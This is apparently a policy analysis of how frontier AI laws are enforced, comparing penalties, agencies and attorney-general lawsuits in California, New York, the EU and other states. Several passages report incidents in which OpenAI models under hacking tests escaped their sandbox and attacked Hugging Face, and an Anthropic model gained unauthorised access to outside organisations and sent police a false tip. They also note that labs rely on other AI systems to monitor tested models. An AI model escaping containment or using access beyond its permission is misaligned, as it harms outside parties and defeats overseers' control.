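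Sarbanes-Oxley also lets the SEC penalize executives without proving that they lied. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and chief financial officer return the bonuses and stock profits they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, even if they did nothing wrong. In 2011 the former chief executive of CSK Auto, whom the SEC had not accused of taking part in the company's fraud, agreed to return $2.8 million. A frontier AI law could copy this by making executives repay the bonus for a release that broke the company's framework. That would remove b directly and be far easier for a state to enforce than a perjury charge.

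### What personal liability costs

Even honest executives have reason to fear a rule that punishes only known falsehoods, because they can't be sure a jury will recognise their honesty. They have to sign statements while the science is unsettled, and the jury will judge them after something has gone wrong. Cautious executives will therefore want a file proving they acted in good faith. Some of that paperwork is useful because it records who checked what, but certificates from forty team leaders, all copied from the same template, add very little.

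Liability for knowing lies can also make ignorance valuable. An executive who never commissions an awkward test cannot know its result.

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2010), by Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter, suggests that the Act had a broader drawback. After it passed, American companies reduced several measures of risk-taking, including investment in research, compared with companies in Britain and Canada. This result concerns the whole Act, so certification can explain only part of the decline. For frontier AI, less risk-taking could also be a benefit, depending on whether companies drop reckless releases or useful research.

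Staff may leave or refuse the job, though there is little direct evidence on how many would, and a requirement aimed at one senior officer would affect few people. The more serious worry is that the people most alert to a model's dangers would be the most reluctant to sign, and a company could replace them with someone less concerned. But a safety officer who can refuse to sign has bargaining power inside the company that an adviser lacks.

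### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but sets no prison penalty for them. The ban also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for a large frontier developer, whether it follows its framework. The ban differs from a perjury rule in what excuses a falsehood because it has a good-faith exemption, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

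| | Early SB 1047 certification | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the penalty | The officer who signed | The company, if it is a large frontier developer |
| What it covers | The yearly certification to the state | Any materially false or misleading statement on the listed subjects |
| What excuses a false statement | An honest belief that it was true | Good faith, but only if the statement was also reasonable |
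| Heaviest penalty | Four years in prison | $1 million |

SB 53 covers more false statements than the perjury clause would have. Suppose a chief executive who has read none of the test results sincerely announces that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. That isn't perjury, because the statement is neither sworn nor a known lie. It could well violate SB 53, because a sincere belief with no basis is not reasonable. The state would also need to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, not beyond reasonable doubt. California therefore now has a sanction for careless falsehoods that the perjury clause would not have supplied, but executives who lie deliberately have much less to fear than they would have under that clause.

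### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23, would go much further than SB 1047. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as the forced dissolution of a company. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the longest terms would apply only in some cases and considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

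These penalties would apply to building AI systems, unlike the perjury clause, which covered false statements to the state. The bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, after which companies would need a federal charter, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

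A third ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Most of the legal objections concern this third ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can already automate such research. A system needs only one listed trait to be covered, and the ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys it, even internally. On that reading, investors in a leading AI company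 could be committing a crime as soon as the law took effect.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A researcher who suspected that a new model might have a banned trait, and trained it anyway, could be guilty without knowing that the model had the trait. This lower standard would avoid the problem that defeated the Scrushy prosecution, and it would remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant. But it makes the fear of being prosecuted for an honest mistake far more reasonable than it was under SB 1047, because researchers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

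Reason also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This complaint is weaker, because criminal law already punishes drunk driving and the unlicensed possession of explosives when nobody gets hurt. Those offences work because people can tell in advance whether they are committing them, but a developer cannot tell that from the phrase "could lead to".

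Other critics agree that there is a danger but disagree with the proposed remedy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and sees a case for a temporary pause, but he objects to a permanent ban by one country alone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) concludes that the proposal "clearly goes too far". Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach.

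In theory, the threat of dissolution would be a very strong deterrent. For a company worth $500 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 53. But prosecutors might never ask for dissolution. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and some 28,000 Americans lost their jobs there. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Prosecutors who remember that case may hesitate to seek dissolution of a company whose models hospitals and banks use, and a developer that expects them to hesitate will take the threat less seriously.

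## Enforcement by an agency or by an attorney general

How seriously a developer takes a penalty depends partly on who would have to seek it. In California, New York and Illinois, that is the attorney general, an elected lawyer who enforces hundreds of laws and usually acts after something has gone wrong. The alternative is a specialist agency with few laws to enforce, its own technical staff, and time to check on companies before anyone complains. The original version of SB 1047 would have used both.

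### The Frontier Model Division

Under SB 1047, an agency called the Frontier Model Division would have read each developer's yearly certification, advised the attorney general on possible violations and issued safety standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill called those standards guidance but required developers to implement them, so in effect the Division could have written binding rules. An early text of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, let the Division charge developers fees, which it could spend only with the legislature's approval.

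The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes how amendments in June 2024 removed the duty to implement the Division's guidance and gave the Division other powers. From 2027 the Division would have decided how much computing power brought a model under the law, although it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. It would also have accredited auditors, and from 2028 every developer would have needed a certificate from one of them before releasing a model. The committee thought these powers let the Division influence "how strictly to enforce compliance", so it added a five-member board to supervise the Division.

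In August, lawmakers abolished the Division and moved most of its work elsewhere, as the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains.

| Task | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive yearly compliance filings and incident reports | Division | Attorney general |
| Update the computing threshold | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Issue safety guidance | Division | Government Operations Agency |
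| Set standards for auditors | Division | Government Operations Agency, through binding regulations |
| Advise the attorney general on possible violations | Division | Nobody in particular |
| Supervise this work | Board of five | Board of nine |

Senator Wiener's office argued that little was lost, because the attorney general had always been the enforcer. Campaigners for AI transparency disagreed in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, a Tech Policy Press commentary. They described the Division as the bill's enforcer and concluded that the August amendments effectively erased its enforcement.

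The sponsor was right about lawsuits, since only the attorney general could sue a developer in every version. The Division could neither fine a company nor stop a release. Some of the August changes helped enforcement. The rules for auditors became binding, the attorney general could demand unredacted safety protocols, and the larger board had to include experts on weapons and cybersecurity.

But p depends on a chain of events, and a lawsuit comes late in that chain. The Division's staff would have worked on the earlier steps. In the invented figures for a narrow law, p is 0.10. If specialists who read every filing raised the chance that someone outside learns of a violation from 0.5 to 0.7, and their advice raised the chance of a case from 0.5 to 0.6, p would be 0.16. Removing those specialists would then cut the expected sanction by about 40 percent, even with the same fine and plaintiff.

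The sponsor was therefore right about who would have sued, but too optimistic about how that person would have learned what to sue over. After the veto, SB 53 also dropped the replacement arrangements, including the board and the auditor regulations.

### Who does what now

| Law | Who receives developers' reports | Who seeks or imposes the main fines | Other oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general, in court | No routine inspections |
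| RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, in court | The office can write rules and charge fees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general and a state emergency agency (audit reports) | Attorney general, in court | Private auditors, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | European Commission, without suing first | The AI Office can evaluate models |

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) reports that the governor's proposed budget would give the office two positions, out of about 1,900 in total, and $618,000 a year for SB 53. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year. In March, the committee's staff recommended leaving both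 requests open.

In August 2025, the department estimated that it would need eight people, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. That estimate included running the incident-reporting system, which is now the job of the Office of Emergency Services. The same eight people should therefore have more time for investigations, provided that the other office shares what it learns with them.

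New York's version comes closer to the Frontier Model Division. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, must set up an office for frontier AI. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this office can write regulations to carry out the law, including new reporting and publication requirements. Large frontier developers must pay an assessment towards the office's running costs. According to Cooley, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state until they have paid it and filed a disclosure statement.

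The office has little power to fine developers. After notice and a hearing, it can impose the $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement or for uncorrected false information in one. The attorney general must still sue to obtain penalties for ignoring a safety framework or hiding an incident. The office may share developers' reports with the attorney general but doesn't have to, which is the same weakness as in California's law.

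### The AI Office's first four months

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which gained its powers on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about systemic risk for providers of the most capable models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and interprets the requests as the end of a grace period. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with model testing.

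The Commission did not name the companies it questioned. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that two of the recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives the reasons for the requests. One of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

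In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had already mentioned recalling models in extreme cases. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered any change to a model so far.

That is a thin record, but four months is a short time for a regulator to finish a case of this kind. The requests put some pressure on providers, who can face the Act's turnover-based fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. California's attorney general, who complains of receiving blog posts and redacted messages from OpenAI, has no comparable penalty under SB 53 for an evasive answer.

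Staffing may limit the office more than its legal powers do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 40 working on AI safety across the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found these resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even so, the office has several times as many people for this work as the ten that California's budget proposed for SB 53.

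### Expertise, rules and money

The first argument for enforcement by an agency is expertise. An investigator who has never seen a safety evaluation will struggle to tell a thorough one from a token one. Specialists who see every developer's reports can also compare them, and may notice that one company has stopped running a test that its competitors still run.

An attorney general can hire specialists too. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* described California Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans to recruit an AI expert and technologists for investigations. In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). But the legislature has been slow to fund one. A 2025 bill would have required such a programme, and Bonta's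 department expected to need 28 staff and $7 million a year for it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025). The bill stalled in committee that August, according to CalMatters.

A separate agency would cost more. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) for a proposed California ballot measure put the cost of a frontier AI commission in the tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties on the companies. Even $20 million would be about seven times what the governor's budget proposed for SB 53, though still small compared with the revenue of the companies that would pay most of it.

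Rulemaking affects p in a less obvious way. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that its own framework was ambiguous. An agency with New York's powers might require every safety report to state which risk tier a model falls into and why. A missing tier would then be easy to spot and hard to defend. An attorney general can only ask a judge to read the existing words strictly, and may wait years for the answer. (It is less clear that New York's $1 million penalty would apply to every new rule the office might write.)

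A lawsuit against a company as rich as OpenAI could easily cost the state more than $1 million, and an attorney general's lawyers can work on price-fixing, pollution or consumer fraud instead. A lower maximum fine makes the lawsuit less attractive compared with that other work, so cutting the fine (F) may also reduce the chance of a case (p). An agency that enforces only one law has less other work to choose from, so it is less likely to respond this way.

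### Elections and independence

An elected enforcer has reason to choose cases that voters understand. In the Reuters interview, Bonta talked about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or explain how to commit suicide, and an investigation into sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot. His office moved quickly on these serious harms. A developer that leaves a risk assessment out of a safety report probably has less to fear from an elected official, at least until something goes wrong.

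When something does go wrong, the same pressure can make an attorney general act quickly. Bonta sued OpenAI under general state law less than four months after its models attacked Hugging Face, while the AI Office was still asking questions. A court may take years to decide such a case, but a developer thinking about the days after a public disaster may well fear an attorney general more than an agency.

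The best argument for enforcement by attorneys general is their independence from the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and frontier AI has several of the conditions for this. A handful of companies employ most of the experts an agency would want to hire, and many of the agency's staff could expect to earn far more at one of those companies. New York's office will depend on assessments from the companies it supervises, and SB 1047 reserved one of the five seats on its planned board for the AI industry. An attorney general deals with thousands of businesses and doesn't depend on any one of them.

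Attorneys general also have trial lawyers who know how to question a hostile witness, and they can add claims under other laws when a specialist statute is inadequate. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* argues that state authorities are often the first to hear complaints and can respond quickly. The argument is more convincing for consumer products than for hidden safety failures, because customers cannot tell that a company skipped a test.

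Attorneys general are not fully independent, because candidates for the office raise campaign money and a successor can drop a predecessor's priorities. The EU's AI Office is also exposed to politics, because it is part of the European Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States.

### Dealing with the same regulator again

A company that expects to face the same regulator for years has more to lose than one fine. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) uses a model to explain why many firms complied with environmental law even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In the model, the regulator inspects firms with a bad record much more often than other firms.

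Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer $500,000 a year, the fine for violating it is $1 million, and the agency normally catches 20 percent of violators each year. The expected annual fine is $200,000, so the developer violates the rule. Once caught, it spends three years on a watch list, where the annual chance of being caught is 80 percent. The expected fine rises to $800,000, so the developer complies. On average, it violates the rule for five years, then obeys it for three.

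With a watch list, the developer complies in three years out of eight. If the agency spread the same effort evenly, it would catch 42.5 percent of violators every year, the expected fine would be $425,000, and the developer would never comply. A watch list therefore gets some compliance out of a fine that is too small to deter violations by itself, which is relevant to any state that has cut its fine ceiling by 90 percent.

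Keeping such a list takes steady monitoring, which agencies ordinarily do. An attorney general can monitor a company in a similar way through a settlement that requires it to file reports for several years. Bonta's office also has a continuing relationship with OpenAI. It helped oversee the company's restructuring in 2025 and told the company that it has an "ongoing interest" in product safety.

Familiarity between a regulator and the companies it oversees can also weaken enforcement. The AI Office decided not to send formal requests to developers it already talked to. That may have been a sensible use of a small staff, but it also gives companies a reason to be friendly, whether or not they are careful. The best defence is probably to let someone else act if the regulator does not.

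### What California's privacy law suggests

In California, both an agency and the attorney general enforce the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people stop businesses from selling their personal data. The attorney general has enforced it since July 2020. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in November 2020, has enforced it since July 2023. The agency has a five-member board and a guaranteed budget of at least $10 million a year. It writes regulations, can audit companies, and imposes fines through its own hearings, while the attorney general has to sue. Both can seek roughly $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional or involved a child's data.

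By the end of 2025 the two enforcers had announced nine cases under the Act between them.

| Enforcer | Company | Date | Penalty | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Sold data without saying so and ignored opt-outs |
| Attorney general | DoorDash | February 2024 | $375,000 | Sold customers' data without notice |
| Attorney general | Tilting Point | June 2024 | $500,000 | Shared children's data from a mobile game |
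| Attorney general | Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Shared data hinting at readers' illnesses |
| Attorney general | Sling TV | October 2025 | $530,000 | Made opting out difficult |
| Attorney general | Jam City | November 2025 | $1.4 million | Offered no proper opt-out in mobile games |
| Agency | Honda | March 2025 | $632,500 | Demanded too much information to opt out |
| Agency | Todd Snyder | May 2025 | $345,178 | Left a broken opt-out tool online for 40 days |
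| Agency | Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ignored opt-outs and gave job applicants no notice |

The attorney general's six cases average about $926,000 and the agency's three about $776,000. Measured from the date each could start enforcing, both brought roughly one case a year, and in 2025 they brought three each. The subjects are nearly identical too. (In February 2026 the attorney general settled with Disney for $2.75 million, more than any penalty in the table.)

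The agency also fined several data brokers, mostly between $30,000 and $60,000, for failing to register under a separate state law. These cases, which are not in the table, show the clearest difference between the agency and the attorney general. They are small and dull, and an elected official gains little from bringing them. They are also the cases most similar to a frontier developer filing a document late, which suggests that an agency would be more likely than an attorney general to punish routine breaches of SB 53.

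In other respects, the agency and the attorney general have worked more alike than the theory predicts. The agency found Honda's violations during a review of connected cars, and the attorney general found Sling TV's in a similar sweep of streaming services. Despite its special powers, the agency had to ask a court to enforce a subpoena against Tractor Supply. The agency was also open to pressure, and in 2025 it narrowed its planned rules on automated decisions after objections from business groups and Governor Newsom.

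Nine cases are too few to show which enforcer deters more. Nobody knows how many companies broke the privacy law without being caught, and each enforcer's presence may have changed how the other behaved. All nine cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how well the attorney general does at trial. They also leave out warnings. In the first year of enforcement, the attorney general reported that three quarters of the companies it notified fixed the problem within 30 days.

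An agency's technical staff should matter more for frontier AI than they have for privacy, because outsiders can try an opt-out button but cannot see a developer's internal tests.

Having two enforcers could still be worth copying. If an attorney general and an agency each have an even chance of opening a case and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 75 percent. Using the figures for the narrow law, p then rises from about 0.10 to 0.15, with no change in the fine. The actual gain would be smaller, because the two would often agree on which cases not to pursue, or each might wait for the other. New York has the beginnings of this arrangement, but its new office can impose only up to $1,000 a day for a missing form, so for now only the attorney general can penalize a developer that breaks its safety promises.

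## General state law when the AI law does not apply

When an AI law is too narrow or too weak, an attorney general can use older laws that cover almost every business. California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance let the state seek court orders and payments that SB 53 does not provide. Attorney General Bonta is using both against OpenAI over a cyberattack that SB 53 did not require the company to report. If lawsuits like this one usually succeed, the cuts to AI-specific penalties matter less than one would expect from the fine ceilings.

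### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state has to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company meant no deception and nobody lost money. California's appeal courts disagree about the test for "unfair". Some weigh the harm a practice does against its benefits, while others ask whether it goes against a policy set out in a specific law.

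The procedure favours the state because the burden of proof is as light as under SB 53, and the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that a company facing these penalties has no right to a jury.

A public nuisance is a danger or interference that affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at once. The state must show that it is substantial and unreasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the danger or paying for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to clean up lead paint in older homes.

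| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A breach of one of the Act's duties | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | A substantial and unreasonable danger to many people |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus money taken from customers | The cost of removing the danger |
| Court orders the attorney general can seek | None named in the Act | Stop or change the practice | Remove the danger |

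A large developer that publishes no frontier AI framework breaks SB 53, and the state could argue that this also violates the general law's ban on unlawful business practices. Penalties for unfair competition are normally added to any others. One missing document would add at most $2,500, but the state could also ask a judge to order the developer to publish it. A court can act against a company that only "proposes to engage" in a banned practice, so it can issue an order before any harm occurs.

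### From the attack to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Pho, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The narrowed definition of an incident excludes most events that injure nobody.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a further reason, that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is probably too strong, because the exclusion covers evaluations that a developer designs to make a model deceive it, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. But the Act's deception provision also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had another argument for staying silent.

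Fifteen attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. They demanded that the company keep all relevant documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law, so the letter relied on consumer protection and privacy statutes. It could not force OpenAI to stop anything, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter can expect a judge to hold that against it.

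California opened its own investigation in September, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, and served a subpoena at the end of that month. On Monday, November 16, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company that the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. (The state's online announcement has a timestamp from the previous day.)

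In its complaint, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of both carelessness and deception. It alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed several weeks of signs that the models had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

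The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and news reports of the suit do not mention an SB 53 claim. This is a little surprising, because the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about safety, and these allegations closely resemble two of the breaches that SB 53 punishes.

California may have had several reasons to leave SB 53 out of its complaint. Only departures from the published framework violate SB 53, and an internal policy may not be part of that framework. The Act's good-faith exemption might also protect OpenAI's statements, and the Act does not specify a court order that would change how the company tests its models. California may still rely on SB 53 later by amending the complaint or by treating a breach of the Act as an unlawful business practice.

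### What California wants from OpenAI

California is asking for an order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

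Giving up profits works differently from a fine, because the amount rises with whatever the company gained. If a court takes back the whole gain G whenever the state wins, the developer complies when

G < p × (F + L + G)

Without a fine or other losses, this condition can never hold, because p is at most 1. A company with a one-in-five chance of having to return its profits still expects to keep four fifths of them, so the order can supplement a fine but can't replace it. In the report's first example, where G was $1.5 million and p was 0.2, F and L together had to exceed $7.5 million. If the company also had to return its gain, that threshold would fall to $6 million.

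It is also unclear what OpenAI gained from an internal test. The company did not sell the test, and presumably benefited through a better model or an earlier release. Refunds are difficult too, because under the Unfair Competition Law they normally return what a company took from someone. Hugging Face was the obvious victim, but it had not paid OpenAI for anything in connection with the attack. Customers who bought subscriptions because they believed OpenAI's safety promises would fit the law better, if the state can find them.

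The order to change practices may therefore matter more to OpenAI than the money. If a judge required outside monitoring of every dangerous test, for instance, the company could face years of costs and delays, and breaking the order would be contempt of court.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told reporters that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

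The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some basis. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Anthropic's models have also caused incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police. But a common practice can still be unfair or dangerous, and the complaint does not rebut the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public.

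The case has barely begun. On November 22, Bonta explained in his weekly newsletter why he had sued (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and a trial could be years away.

### Counting violations at $2,500 each

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs 400 violations at $2,500 each to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The law does not define a single violation, so courts choose a unit that suits the case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per customer, regardless of how many false statements the customer heard. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons, the courts counted violations by day, and the penalties totaled about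 $6.8 million.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how penalties per violation can add up to a large total. California sued the company in 2016 for hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. The trial judge estimated how many misleading brochures, instructions and other communications had reached Californians and treated each one as a violation. Many counted twice because they also broke the state's false advertising law, which carries the same $2,500 maximum.

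The judge counted 275,195 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The appeal court removed the part that covered sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said. It upheld the rest, about $302 million, which is 302 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

Several units are possible in the OpenAI case. The number of customers in the table's last row is invented, and each sum is for one defendant.

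| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each automated action that Hugging Face recorded in the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety statement | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

If the court counts each dangerous event as one violation, the maximum penalty is smaller than a single SB 53 fine. The maximum becomes very large only if the court counts something that occurs many times, and *Johnson & Johnson* supports doing that for deceptive communications. A court is much less likely to count each automated action, because it would not normally treat every keystroke in a computer break-in as a separate business practice. Under general law, a developer therefore probably faces far larger penalties for misleading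 the public about its safeguards than for having poor ones.

Whatever developers publish about safety can become evidence in a deception case, which gives them a reason to say as little as the law allows. SB 53 limits how little they can say by requiring them to publish some information. The disclosure duties in an AI law may therefore increase a developer's legal risk under general state law, even if the AI law's own fines are small.

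Judges do not have to award the maximum. They must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the violations were, and how much the company can afford to pay. The penalty also cannot be so disproportionate that it violates the constitution. In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, the California Supreme Court said that judges should compare a penalty with those in similar statutes. OpenAI could cite SB 53's $1 million limit for that comparison. The state would answer that *Johnson & Johnson* also involved a small penalty for each of many violations. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, California's lower limit would reduce penalties under general law as well.

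### Florida, other states and the Federal Trade Commission

States that have never passed a frontier AI law can also use general law. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026 over harms that it attributes to ChatGPT, including violence and suicide. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive or unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The state wants damages, an injunction, the company's profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that rate, 100 violations would total $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

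Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, which SB 53's penalty clause would not allow. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the nuisance claim unusual and says it could set a precedent for chatbots. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Florida had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, after officials read chat logs from the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. General law can therefore expose a company to criminal liability, which the AI laws have dropped, but nobody has yet shown that these facts amount to a crime.

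In October, eight more states sued OpenAI. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia and violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the product.

States do not always have to staff such cases themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the private law firm representing Kentucky in a chatbot case helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. Such firms often work for a share of the proceeds, so a potential penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars can attract lawyers who would not take a case for a share of $1 million.

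The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also using a general law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices resembles California's, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It has to obtain an order before it can seek fines, which can then exceed $50,000 for each breach.

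Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know it. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that the groups want a court to halt further development.

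The plaintiffs ask only for an injunction because private plaintiffs cannot collect the $2,500 penalties. They must also show that they lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to fight the challenged practice. An order to stop building frontier models would cost a developer far more than any fine in the state AI laws, but a judge may well consider that a decision for the legislature.

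### How far general law can replace the lost penalties

The penalties in AI laws may add little deterrence for conduct that could end in a public disaster, because that conduct can also lead to large penalties under general law. Suppose that skipping a safety test carries a 10 percent chance of an AI law's maximum fine of $10 million, and a 2 percent chance of an incident that leads to a $300 million penalty under general law. The expected penalty is $7 million, of which $6 million comes from general law. If lawmakers cut the AI law's maximum fine to $1 million, the expected penalty falls to $6.1 million, a drop of 13 percent.

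For a late document, however, the same cut would lower the expected sanction by about 90 percent, because general law might add only $2,500 if the state won. An attorney general can sometimes use a general penalty where the AI law has none, but if the legislature removed the duty to publish the document, general law would normally add nothing, because there would be no unlawful practice left to punish.

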